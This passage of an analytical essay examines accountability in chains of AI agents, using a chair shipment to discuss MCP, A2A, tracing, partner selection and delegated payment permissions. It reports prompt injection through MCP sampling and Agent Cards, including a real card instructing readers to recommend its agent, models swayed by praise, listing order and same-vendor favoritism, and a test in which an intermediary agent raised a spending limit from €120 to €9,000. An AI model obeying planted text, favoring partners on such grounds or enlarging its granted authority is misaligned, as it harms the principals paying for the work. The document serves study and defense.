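Suppose the data company also offers a tool that uses the company's own language model to summarize the official notes on a customs heading. The model selects which notes matter and may summarize the same notes differently next time. This is still a tool, because the model performs one fixed step and doesn't decide what to do next. But it resembles an agent when it comes to checking, because the broker can't test it once and expect the same output next week.

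MCP's sampling feature lets a tool server use the host's model instead of its own. The server sends a prompt to the client, the host runs it on its model, and the client returns the text. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the client controls which model is used and what the server may ask, and that the server needs no account with a model company. The project's documentation for Python programmers calls this borrowing the client's model.

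The 2025 revision presented sampling as a way for servers to "implement agentic behaviors" by nesting model calls inside other server features (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A server could call the model repeatedly within a single tool call. The data company would then write the instructions and the broker would supply the model, so neither company would run the whole agent.

The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling. It still works, but new software should not adopt it, and the maintainers may remove it in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026). Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gave three reasons. Sampling is hard to build properly, since the host needs human approval, model selection and security checks. Few clients had adopted it since 2024. It also gives attackers a way to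 plant instructions in the host's model or extract data through it. He proposed that servers call a model company directly instead.

This change improves the host's security but reduces what it can see. With sampling, the server's prompt and the model's reply both pass through the host, so the broker can log them and knows that a model took part. If the data company calls a model directly instead, its prompt goes to a model company that the broker may never have heard of, and nothing in the result shows that another model was involved.

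The loss is probably small, because few hosts supported sampling and a server could always call its own model without disclosing it. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation described the change favorably as a narrowing of MCP's responsibilities.

The same revision deprecated a feature that let a server send log messages to the client. Van Gent judged that ordinary logging software does this better. For a remote server, though, ordinary logging leaves the records with the server's operator unless it chooses to share them.

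### A server that asks questions back

If a server needs more information in the middle of a call, it can return a result marked "input required", with its questions and a string that records its progress. The host collects the answers, and the client resends the original call with the answers and the string. In the July announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase mentioned two uses for this, confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data.

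Model Context Protocol (2025) describes two ways a server can ask the user for information, and Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps both. In form mode, the user fills in fields that the server specifies. In URL mode, the user goes to a web page for sensitive interactions that must not pass through the client. The host can then log that it sent the user to a page, but not what they entered there. This gap in the record is deliberate, because it protects secrets.

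The data company's server could have requested the frame material, but the request would have gone to the users of the broker's host, who are the broker's staff and have never seen the chairs. The retailer has the answer, so the broker's agent would have to set its A2A task to "input required", wait for the retailer's assistant to reply, and then repeat the lookup. Both protocols have a status of that name, but neither connects it to the other's, so the broker's programmers have to build that link.

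When a server asks questions, the exchange can feel more like a conversation with a consultant than a lookup. But asking questions doesn't make the server an agent, since a fixed program can detect an empty field and ask for it to be filled in, as web forms do.

### A server that works for hours

A tool call normally ends when the result comes back. MCP's optional Tasks extension, which Amazon's cloud division contributed, lets a server answer with a task instead. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server returns an identifier and a status, and the client polls the server until the task ends. The client must keep the identifier because the extension has no function for listing tasks.

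The server is the "sole decider" of whether a call becomes a task. The client states on each request that it supports tasks, but it can't ask for one. If the broker's client leaves out that statement, the server must not create a task, and a server that can't do the work any other way returns an error. So a lookup that took one second when the broker tested it might later become a task that takes six hours, even with the same tool name and arguments.

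An MCP task can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled, and A2A has a counterpart to each state. The meanings don't match exactly, because MCP counts a task as completed even if the tool reported an error. A server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop working on it, and it may delete a task after a period it sets itself.

The remaining difference from A2A is the form of the request. An MCP client sends arguments that fit a schema, while an A2A client sends a message that can state a goal in ordinary language. Even this difference is small, because a schema can consist of a single text field. If the data company named that field "request", the broker's model could in effect delegate a task by writing "Find the right customs code for these chairs and get a second opinion if in doubt".

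A tool's running time does not show whether it is a remote agent. The data company might offer a tool that recalculates 50,000 customs codes overnight with a fixed program, which makes no decisions. It might also offer one that reads the notes for a single product, finds two plausible codes, asks another company's agent for a view and then chooses, which would make it a remote agent by the test above. In both cases the broker would see "working" for hours, perhaps with an optional progress message that the server wrote.

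So the test gives clear answers only to someone who knows what happens behind the server. MCP doesn't require the data company to disclose whether a model or another company contributes to its answers, or to give notice when that changes, but the broker could ask for both in their contract.

### Joining the records

The 2026 revision does provide something for reconstructing events afterwards. Software that monitors other software often records a job as a trace, which consists of spans. A span is the record of one operation, such as a single lookup, with its start and end times. MCP reserves a place in each request for a trace context, a short piece of text that lets different programs' spans refer to each other. The specification gives this example:

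`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

DZone, a site for programmers, lists the parts as a version number, an identifier for the whole trace, an identifier for the span that made the call, and some flags. When the data company's server receives the call, it can open its own span under the same trace identifier and record the broker's span as the parent. If it then calls a model company, it passes on the trace identifier with its own span's identifier. Anyone who holds all the spans can arrange those with the same trace identifier into a tree.

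Several software kits already sent trace context before a Model Context Protocol proposal standardized the names of its fields. The proposal did so because kits that used different names would have broken the traces. DZone's article describes sending trace context as a requirement, but the final specification only sets the format for clients that send it.

The Model Context Protocol project said in its May 2026 release candidate announcement that a trace could follow a call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as a single tree. This works if all the spans go to the same monitoring system, which is easy to arrange inside one company. Langfuse, which sells such a system, says that client and server produce separate traces by default, and suggests keeping the traces separate when different teams manage the client and the server.

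In the chairs case, the records belong to different companies:

| Record | Who holds it | What the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the job | Retailer | Nothing more |
| The broker's agent books transport and requests a code | Broker | The broker keeps the trace identifier and hands over its spans |
| The tool server finds the code | Data company | The broker passes the identifier on, and the data company records it and hands over its spans |
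| A model chooses the code, if one does | Data company and perhaps a model company | The data company passes the identifier on, and each company hands over its spans |

The identifier shows which records at different companies belong together, but it doesn't give access to them. If the data company withholds its spans, the tree ends at the broker's lookup, and the retailer knows that a wrong code came back but not why. The company at fault has the most reason to withhold its records, so the missing records are likely to be the ones that would explain the error.

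A break in the middle of a trace is worse than one at the end. If the broker starts a new trace when it calls the data company, the retailer's identifier will not appear in the data company's files. Even if the data company kept perfect records and handed them all over, the retailer would have to match them by time and content. The retailer also needs the broker to tell it that the data company exists.

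Even with a full set of spans, trace context doesn't stop a company from altering its own records, and neither does the shared identifier in A2A's Traceability extension. A span may also show that a lookup took 40 milliseconds but not which row of the table it read.

If the broker's spans included the arguments and the result, they alone would show that its agent asked about a "chair" without naming a material and accepted the first answer. That might be all the retailer needs for a complaint against the broker. To find out whether the error came from a table, a model or yet another company's agent, the retailer would also need the data company's records.

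The broker may have a legitimate reason to break the trace. If an identifier stays the same through a whole job, the data company can use it to link lookups that it might not otherwise know belong together. The proposal warns that trace context may include such identifiers. To keep its customers' business private, a broker could replace the retailer's identifier with a new one before passing requests on, and keep a list that matches the two. The retailer's ability to trace the work on the chairs past the broker would then depend on that list.

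## How a model chooses which outside agent gets the work

How the retailer's assistant found a freight broker matters for the question of design, because people usually call whoever picks a system's parts its designer, and here a model picked one of the parts while the job was under way.

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. According to the draft, an agent can learn about its partners before a task begins, for instance from a file its operator has written. It can also search for a partner during the task when it needs help.

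In the chairs case, the assistant might have to pick one of three brokers that the retailer's staff have vetted, or it might search an open registry, where any company can list an agent, and pick from the results.

### Approved lists and open registries

Limiting which agents the assistant can find is safer than writing the retailer's list into the assistant's instructions, where a model might overlook it. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry on Amazon's AgentCore that leaves draft and retired agents out of its search results. An assistant that finds partners only through this search won't find an agent that the company hasn't published.

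An open registry works more like a search engine. AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project that builds such registries, describes an application that sends the registry a description of the job and gets back a ranked list of agents. The project's simplified sample program gives the job to the first agent on the list that has a valid signature and accepts the call. If it cannot confirm the publisher's identity, it only prints a warning. No model compares the candidates in this program, so the registry's ranking in effect determines which agent gets the job.

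The ranking matters even if a model makes the final choice. A model that reads every card in a registry must process more text as the registry grows, so the system in *SSR* (2026) ranks the cards first and shows the model only a fixed number from the top. If that number is ten, the agent ranked eleventh can't get the job.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes something in between, a registry that removes candidates that lack the required trust status or login level, or whose registration has expired, before it returns results. The retailer might still get an unfamiliar broker. The registry would at least have tied that broker to an identity and a key, though this doesn't show that the broker can classify a chair.

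### Testing how models choose partners

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when nobody assigns them partners. It used 11 models from seven vendors (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax), a set fixed on 29 April 2026. One model at a time acted as the orchestrator, which received a task and could either do it alone or pass parts of it to the other ten. A model that received a part saw only the text the orchestrator wrote for it.

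The tasks came from three existing tests. GAIA consists of research questions that require tools, and an answer counts only if it matches the known one exactly. In τ-bench, the model deals with a simulated airline or shop customer and must follow the company's rules. BFCL compares the function calls a model makes with the correct ones. Gao and colleagues also recorded each task's dollar cost at freeze-date prices.

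Every model first ran a fifth of the tasks, which gave its pass rate on seven skills, such as finding information and calculating. Each of the 11 orchestrators then ran the remaining 425 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs. The conditions differed in what the orchestrator knew about the other models. In the three conditions shown in the middle rows of the table, it could also look up fuller profiles.

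| What the orchestrator knew | GAIA score | Cost per GAIA task | Hand-overs per GAIA task | Hand-overs that went to the best-rated model, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 40.7% | $0.211 | 0.41 | 14.2% |
| A person's summary of public information, in the prompt | 39.5% | $0.194 | 0.28 | 7.5% |
| Pass rates from the practice tasks, in the prompt | 40.3% | $0.197 | 0.31 | 20.8% |
| Summaries by two AI judges, in the prompt | 39.3% | $0.205 | 0.29 | 15.5% |
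| Pass rates, only if it looked them up | 40.8% | $0.199 | 0.19 | 29.5% |

Knowing more about the other models made no clear difference to orchestrators' scores on any of the three tests, but it did change which models got the work. Orchestrators that saw only the models' names picked the best-rated model for the skill 14.2% of the time, little better than the 10% expected from random choice. When they could look up pass rates, they picked it 29.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend letting a model look up information about possible partners instead of putting it all in the prompt.

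I would discount this result somewhat, for reasons that lie in the design. -- 

Gao and colleagues determined the best choice from the same pass rates that an orchestrator could look up, so the test partly measured whether models looked up the answer. The prompts that came with this information also told models when delegating was worthwhile, but the names-only prompt did not. Orchestrators that looked up pass rates delegated less, so their 29.5% is about 36 good choices out of 122, against 48 out of 339 with names only.

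Better choices of agent could hardly have raised the scores much, because the models kept most of the work. On τ-bench they delegated 89 times in 7,260 runs. Gao and colleagues estimate that sending every task to the best-rated model would raise scores by 15 to 31 percentage points. They call this an optimistic upper bound, since it assumes that no details get lost in the hand-over, such as the word "steel" in a customs job.

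### Did models favor their own vendor?

Gao and colleagues also counted how often an orchestrator chose a model from its own vendor. Four vendors had two models each in the pool, so each of their models had one same-vendor partner among ten possible partners and would send it 10% of the work if it chose at random. The other three vendors had one model each, so their models had no same-vendor partner to prefer.

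| Orchestrator | Its only sibling | Hand-overs counted | Share sent to the sibling | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 52 | 36.5% | 3.65 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 | 18.5% | 1.85 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 594 | 15.3% | 1.53 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 14.8% | 1.48 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Not given | 7% | 0.70 times |

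Anthropic's models showed no preference either way. Anthropic's and Google's models received more than their share of the work that other companies' models delegated.

The GPT-5.5 figure is the most striking, but it comes from 19 hand-overs where chance would predict about five. The count of 594 is the same for two models, which may be an error. Because each model has only one sibling, the test also can't separate a preference for a vendor from a preference for one particular model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% on GAIA by itself, so Gemini 3 Flash had a good reason to send it work. Quality explains GPT-5.5's choices less well, since its sibling is the weaker model, although GPT-5.5 may have been saving money.

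The result only partly applies to the chair example, because DecisionBench gave the orchestrators model names and an Agent Card has no field for the model behind an agent. The retailer's assistant could favor a broker that runs on its own vendor's model only if the broker's description mentioned the model.

DecisionBench also differs from delegation to other companies' agents because its partners were bare models reached through a single service. The researchers wrote or generated the descriptions, so no seller was trying to win the work. Gao and colleagues ran each combination once. Their strongest models are no longer current. Anthropic, for example, has released newer versions of Claude Opus than the 4.7 in the pool. The percentages may not hold for newer models, though anyone can repeat the test with them.

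### How a listing's wording changes the choice

Sellers write the descriptions in an open registry. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave a model one request and two tool listings and made it call one of the tools. The listings differed in one respect, such as a sentence of praise with no checkable claim. Wang ran every pair in both orders and fixed the hypotheses and analysis of the main studies in advance.

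Four kinds of praise together made models about 43 percentage points more likely to pick the praised tool. Praise worked about as well as a verifiable specification. When two listings were identical, the models picked the first one more often by about 72 percentage points.

Praise also led models to pick tools that could not do the job, but only when the limit was a number. The smaller of the two models picked a tool with too low a limit in 51% of trials with praise, up from 16% without it. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. A retailer's assistant would probably avoid a broker that works only in Canada, but might choose one that takes at most 12 pallets for a job of 400 chairs. The errors were common when the request and the limit used different units, such as chairs and pallets, though Wang notes that six applications are too few to establish the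 cause.

Putting limits in separate fields, with no sales text beside them, raised the smaller model's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Wang suggests that registries do this and shuffle the order of listings. The main results cover two small OpenAI models and are provisional until independent raters check the phrases. An exploratory study of five models found that all favored sales language, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second listing to the first.

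*BiasBusters* (2025) found similar biases in an older set of models choosing among tools that did the same thing. Models from several vendors tended to favor the same tools, and rewording the instructions changed which tools they favored but didn't remove the bias. If that holds for freight, assistants at many unrelated retailers could send their work to the same broker even though none of the retailers chose it.

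### What real Agent Cards contained

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains for an Agent Card at the standard address and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people read every card and labeled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 cards and discussed the other 10. The final count was 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious ones and one malicious one.

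Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, also found few cards. He checked 22,341 hosts connected with companies that offer software interfaces, and 65 providers served a card. He reports that only ten of these met every structural requirement, but that seems too harsh because he counts using the supportedInterfaces field as a fault, while Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list it as required in version 1.0.

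So an assistant that searched the public web for a freight broker would have very few agents to choose from. Neither count includes private registries, where companies may list many more agents, but for now the approved list is probably the more realistic version of the chairs case.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the ways of abusing a card into three groups: attempts to influence which agent a model selects, false descriptions of what the agent does, and text hidden from automatic checks. The marketing text on one real card, for an agent that analyzes cryptocurrencies, included an instruction for readers to recommend the agent above others.

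SecCard is a checker that first tests a card's structure, then uses fixed rules to look for suspicious patterns. It also has a separate language model judge the card's meaning. That model has no tools, so a card that fools it can't make it take any action. Nine models were tested in this role.

On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the human labels. It caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones, so about a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the benign cards, which would make it useless for choosing a broker.

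The researchers also inserted each of ten kinds of manipulation into 60 benign real cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On a further 260 cards that a model wrote for the test, the nine judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. How well such a check works for a retailer therefore depends heavily on which model it picks.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mainly argue that a valid signature doesn't make a card's claims true or its text safe for a model to read. SecCard handles false claims less well than text meant to steer a model, because the judge sees only the card and can't tell whether a plainly worded claim is true. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with a benign card may still misbehave once it has the job, and they did not measure how often a manipulated card wins work from an assistant.

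### Who designed the shipment?

The retailer, the broker and the model that chose the broker all have some claim to have designed the arrangement that moved the chairs.

The retailer's claim is strongest if it listed three brokers. Its staff could then read each broker's card, open an account and send a trial shipment, so the retailer would already have accepted whichever broker the assistant picked. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) treats deciding which agents may receive a task as part of designing a workflow.

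With an open registry, the retailer chose the registry, the price limit and perhaps some filters, but it did not choose this broker, which might have joined that morning. The retailer could not test every result in advance, but it is still responsible because it could have used a list instead. Thompson's standard for negligent ignorance seems right here, because the retailer could have known that an unfamiliar agent might make this kind of mistake without foreseeing that this broker would.

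The broker can argue that it only advertised. It did not know the retailer existed until the job arrived, and a business doesn't design its customers' plans by describing its services. That defense works well if the broker was one of three on a list, because the retailer could have checked the description or replaced it with its own. It is weaker in an open registry, where the assistant may have had only the description to choose by. If the broker had filled its description with praise, it would have deliberately influenced the choice, and if it had claimed a skill it lacked, the arrangement would have been based on its false statement.

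The broker also chose the data company, and its card did not have to mention that choice in either version. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that A2A's opacity makes liability harder to assign, and they consider checking Agent Cards at scale an unsolved problem.

The model selected the broker, but calling it the designer seems wrong to the extent that its choice depended on accidents. Someone who designs a system has reasons for combining its parts, and a model that would have picked another broker from a reordered list did not have good ones. On an approved list, such an accident does limited harm because all three brokers are acceptable. In an open registry, it could determine whether the chairs go to a competent broker or an incompetent one. In a program like AGNTCY's sample, the model makes no choice, and the registry's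 operator has a better claim to being the designer.

The laboratory that trained the model can't know about the chairs, but it can measure whether the model favors the first listing or responds to praise, and it can try to train this out. A single retailer would have trouble noticing such a bias from its own few shipments.

On balance, the retailer designed the link to the broker in the approved-list version. In the open-registry version it designed only the search, and no one designed the resulting link. In both versions the broker designed the link to the data company, and nobody considered the two links together. The retailer could change this by listing only brokers that name their sources of customs codes and report any changes to them. Its staff would then be approving the data company along with the broker, and could ask how the data company arrives at its codes before any chairs leave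 Gdańsk.

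## How permission passes along a chain of agents

Once the assistant has picked a broker, the broker's agent may need permission to book a lorry, file a customs declaration and charge the retailer for both. The web login that A2A relies on shows that a request came from the retailer's account, but not how much authority the retailer delegated with it.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. A permission's scope is the set of actions it covers, such as reading an order or booking freight.

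An agent can act for a person by impersonation or by delegation. Under impersonation, it uses the person's identity, so the service it contacts can't distinguish the agent from the person. If the buyer gave the assistant her password for the broker's website, the broker's log would show that she had booked the lorry herself. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and presents evidence of whom it represents, so the log would show that the assistant booked the lorry for the buyer. Anyone who later wants to know whether a person or a program made a mistake needs a log that records the delegation.

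### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes the basic danger. A computer company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the file, which the user had no permission to change, because the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

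Hardy concluded that the compiler acted on authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed that a caller should pass the compiler a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user had no capability for the billing file, so he could not have passed one to the compiler.

An agent that works for many customers is in the same position as the compiler. The broker's agent can read every customer's bookings because it needs them to do its job. If a client agent asks what another furniture company paid for the same route, the broker's agent might look it up and answer. The booking database would allow the lookup because the broker's agent is entitled to read the bookings.

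Unlike a compiler, which receives the file name in a fixed place, an agent receives requests in ordinary language, mixed with documents and messages that other people wrote. Its model cannot reliably tell its own customer's instructions from ones that somebody planted in a document. Each hop adds another agent with broad rights of its own, and each service checks the rights of its direct caller, so a request that the first agent had no right to make can succeed two hops later.

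### A token for the buyer and the assistant

A program usually proves its permissions by attaching a token, a piece of data that a login server issues, to its requests. OAuth is the common standard for this on the web. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an extension published in January 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that records delegation.

The assistant sends the retailer's login server a token that represents the buyer and a second one that represents itself. If the server's policy allows it, the assistant gets back a new token that contains both identities. With invented values, its main fields might be these:

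| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | retailer-login | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` | buyer-17 | The person on whose behalf the request is made |
| `act` | purchasing-assistant | The program that is acting for her |
| `aud` | broker-agent | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | book_shipment | What the token permits |
| `exp` | Today, 18:00 | When it expires |

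Under impersonation the `act` field would be missing, and the broker would see only the buyer.

The standard also covers longer chains. If the broker's agent exchanged this token for another one, the new token could contain the earlier actor inside the current one:

`"sub": "buyer-17", "act": {"sub": "broker-agent", "act": {"sub": "purchasing-assistant"}}`

The service that receives the token can read the whole chain, but RFC 8693 requires it to base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information. The data company could therefore record that the request began with the retailer's assistant, which would help the retailer later, but it would decide whether to answer based on the buyer, the broker's agent and the scope.

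A single login server can do all the exchanges within one company, but between companies it is harder to settle who issues the second token. The data company would have to trust a login server that has a record of the retailer's buyer, even though the data company has had no dealings with the retailer. A scope is also just a list of words, with no natural place for a limit of €6,000. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 addition to OAuth, lets programs state such details in structured form.

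### Passing on less than one holds

Attenuation means passing on fewer permissions than one holds. If Sᵢ is the set of actions open to the agent at hop i, a chain attenuates when Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ at every hop.

Suppose the retailer has a freight budget of €50,000 and its assistant may draw on all of it.

| Who passes on the right | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Purchasing assistant | Freight purchases up to €50,000 in total |
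| Purchasing assistant | Broker's agent | One shipment of 400 chairs from Gdańsk to Lyon, up to €6,000 |
| Broker's agent | Data company's tool server | One customs lookup for these chairs, no spending |

If somebody tricks the broker's agent, the retailer can lose up to €6,000 through this permission, rather than €50,000. The data company's server can't book anything.

Comparing each hop with the one before doesn't limit total spending, though. If the assistant lets nine brokers spend €6,000 each, every broker's limit is smaller than the assistant's own, but together they can spend €54,000. Somebody has to keep a running total, and whoever pays is the only natural choice.

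The last row is also a little idealized. In practice, the broker probably has its own account with the data company. If so, its right to look up codes wouldn't come from the retailer, and the chain of permissions would end at the broker.

Attenuating permissions would not have prevented the error with the chairs either, because the broker's agent got the wrong code from a single lookup that it was allowed to make. Narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do to its principal by misusing its access, but they don't affect whether it does a permitted job well.

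### Tokens for one server only

Rights can also leak when a server reuses a token that a client gave it, and MCP's authorization rules address this. Under the June 2025 revision, a client requesting a token must state which server it is for. The server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and must never forward a client's token to another service.

If the data company's server calls a model company to help it choose a code, MCP requires the server to obtain a separate token rather than forward the broker's. If the server could forward the broker's token, the model company would treat the request as the broker's, and the data company could do anything the broker is allowed to do there.

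This prevents one kind of confused deputy problem but makes requests harder to trace. The model company now sees the data company as its customer and has no record of the broker or the retailer. Token exchange could add the earlier parties back to the record, but all the companies would have to support it. MCP also makes authorization optional, so a server may not require a token. The rules only determine where a token is valid, so the broker's agent can still use a correctly addressed token to look up information for a customer who should not have it.

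### Testing permission across several A2A hops

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested how well a receiving agent can check both a request and the authority behind it. They simulated a medical reimbursement among four parties, using invented data. A client program starts the claim. A patient's agent writes the authorization, which sets the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action. A hospital's agent checks the claim and passes it to an insurer's agent, which decides the claim.

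The insurer's agent can easily confirm that a request comes from the hospital, but that doesn't prove that the patient's agent authorized this amount. A valid authorization also doesn't prove who is presenting it now. Donno and colleagues therefore kept the two kinds of evidence separate, added them in steps, and measured how long each step took on one computer.

| Set-up | What it adds | Median checking and signing time | Data sent |
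|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Caller context | A signed note about the current sender | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| Authorization record | A protected record of the original authority and the path so far | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| Signed requests | A fresh signature on every request at every hop | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The caller context uses Secure Passport, an example extension that the A2A project publishes with its sample code. The extension defines fields for a client agent's identifier, an optional session identifier and structured information about the agent's situation. Eon's engineers had no such fields when they put the user's name into the context identifier. The extension makes the signature optional, but Donno and colleagues required it. As with a signed Agent Card, the signature doesn't prove that the contents are true. It also doesn't show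 that the patient agreed to anything.

The authorization record contains a hash of the authorization (a short code calculated from its contents, which changes if anyone alters them), the path of hand-overs, an expiry time and a number that the insurer will accept only once. Each signed request also has its own one-time number, because each hop creates a new request while the authorization stays the same. A failed check stops the request before the receiving agent does any work on it.

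Donno and colleagues tried 15 kinds of tampering, including false senders, altered amounts, extra participants and old messages sent again. The checks stopped 14. Five of the 15 each change one field of the same authorization, and a single hash comparison catches all five, so the attacks are less varied than they first appear. The researchers also repeated five attacks 100 times each, and the checks rejected all 500 attempts. They note that this only confirms that the program behaves the same way each time, and doesn't estimate how many attacks it would catch in general.

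The case that got through was a failure of attenuation. Donno and colleagues added the right to approve a reimbursement to the rights that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The program checked that the correct participants appeared in the correct order, but it never compared the rights at one hop with those at the next. They tested this check on its own, and an outsider could not have used the flaw to get through the whole system.

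#### €120 becomes €9,000

A separate test is more worrying for companies that don't know each other. All the parties that handled the authorization record protected it with one shared secret key, so any of them could write a new record as well as check one. The hospital's agent raised an authorization's limit from €120 to €9,000, recalculated the protection with the shared key, and signed the request with its own genuine key. The insurer's agent accepted the request at every check.

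In the chairs case, a broker that held such a key could raise the €6,000 limit to €50,000 before passing the job to a haulier, and the haulier's agent would have no way to notice. Donno and colleagues see this as a limit of sharing a key, not a flaw in the cryptography, which seems right. The patient's agent already had its own signing key, though, and if it had signed the authorization with that key, nobody else could have rewritten the amount. This seems a modest change, but the experiment did not include it.

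The experiment also left out much of what makes delegation between strangers hard. All four parties knew the path in advance, so no agent had to find or choose another. Donno and colleagues set up the keys by hand and did not deal with replacing or withdrawing them. They did not test a server restarting and losing its list of used numbers, or two copies of a server receiving the same message at once. The times exclude the network, although 5 milliseconds is very little compared with the seconds a language model often takes to answer. None of the attacks involved persuading an agent to misuse rights it validly held, which is the form Hardy's problem is most likely to take with a language model.

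### Limits that an intermediary cannot remove

Among the stronger designs that Donno and colleagues suggest is the macaroon, a kind of token from 2014 that any holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen. It uses the same keyed calculation (an HMAC) as their shared-key record, but chains it. The retailer's server keeps a secret key K and calculates

σ₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

and gives σ₀ to the assistant. The assistant adds a restriction and calculates

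σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "one shipment, at most €6,000").

It gives the broker's agent the identifier, the text of the restriction and σ₁, but keeps σ₀ to itself. The broker's agent can add another restriction in the same way to get σ₂. It can't remove the €6,000 limit, because it would need σ₀, which nobody can work out from σ₁. When someone presents the token, the retailer's server starts from K, recalculates every step and compares the result with the one in the token.

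Checking a macaroon requires K, however, so a haulier or data company that received one would have to ask the retailer's server whether it is valid. That server would have to be reachable, and the broker's suppliers would learn who its customer is, which the broker may not want. Signatures at each hop avoid this problem because anyone with the public keys can check them, but every company then needs a trustworthy list of the other companies' keys.

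Other proposals let permission pass through several hops while narrowing the rights. Donno and colleagues list two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2026, the Agent Identity Protocol and the Agent Passport System. Neither draft had been evaluated on A2A at the time of their comparison.

### Signed mandates for payments

Companies have gone further in writing down what an agent may do for payments than for any other area. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an extension that works with A2A and MCP. It assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text that makes a model follow the wrong instructions. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every model and agent, including the shopping agent, as a possible attacker, and AP2 puts the checks in ordinary program code.

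AP2's central document is the mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorized. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and with what, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, with limits for a purchase still to be found, or closed, applying to one finished purchase. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the industry association that now develops the standard, says a mandate changes from open to closed once the checkout is final.

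| Document | Who signs it if the user approves the purchase | Who signs it if the agent buys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates (limits) | Not needed | User |
| Checkout (goods and price) | Seller | Seller |
| Closed mandates (this purchase) | User | Agent |
| Checkout receipt | Seller | Seller |
| Payment receipt | Seller's payment processor | Seller's payment processor |

In the chairs example, the broker is the seller. The assistant drafts the open mandates, which might allow one freight booking from one of three brokers for at most €6,000 on the company card. They also contain the assistant's public key, so no other agent can use them. The buyer sees the limits on a screen that runs on fixed code, with no language model, and confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint. This screen is called the trusted surface in AP2.

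The buyer can now leave. The assistant and the broker agree on a price of, say, €5,600, and the broker's server signs a checkout with the details. The assistant then signs closed mandates that contain a hash of that checkout. The company that holds the card details, which AP2 calls the credential provider, checks the payment against the buyer's limits before it releases anything. The broker's server checks the order against the limits meant for sellers. If the credential provider or the broker's server finds a kind of limit it doesn't recognize, it must treat the check as failed, and the buyer may then have to approve the purchase in person.

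AP2 defines limits on sellers, items, amounts, dates and repeat purchases. Item limits rely on product identifiers, which works well for a shoe in two acceptable colours but poorly for a freight quote that doesn't exist until the broker writes it. Companies can define new kinds of limit if they also specify how to check them.

The documentation is inconsistent about the units of the amount limit. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, and a sample mandate writes $200 as 20000. But the example beside the definition is 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A retailer and a card company that interpret the units differently could disagree by a factor of 100 on the one number meant to protect the retailer.

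Repeated use is the other weak point. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to approve a second purchase under the same mandate unless the first one failed or the mandate allows repeats. The companies that handle the payment may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. So this protection depends partly on the shopping agent, which AP2 regards as a possible attacker. The documented safeguard is to guard the agent's signing key with fixed code, which would help if the operator builds it properly.

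### What a dispute could prove

In a dispute, an investigator can compare the mandates and receipts and recalculate the hashes that connect them. If everything matches, the records would show which limits the buyer approved, what the broker offered and at what price, that the assistant's key approved this purchase, and that the payment was for this order only. A broker that charged €7,500 could not claim that the buyer had agreed to it. If the card company had paid anyway, the records would show that it missed a limit it was supposed to check.

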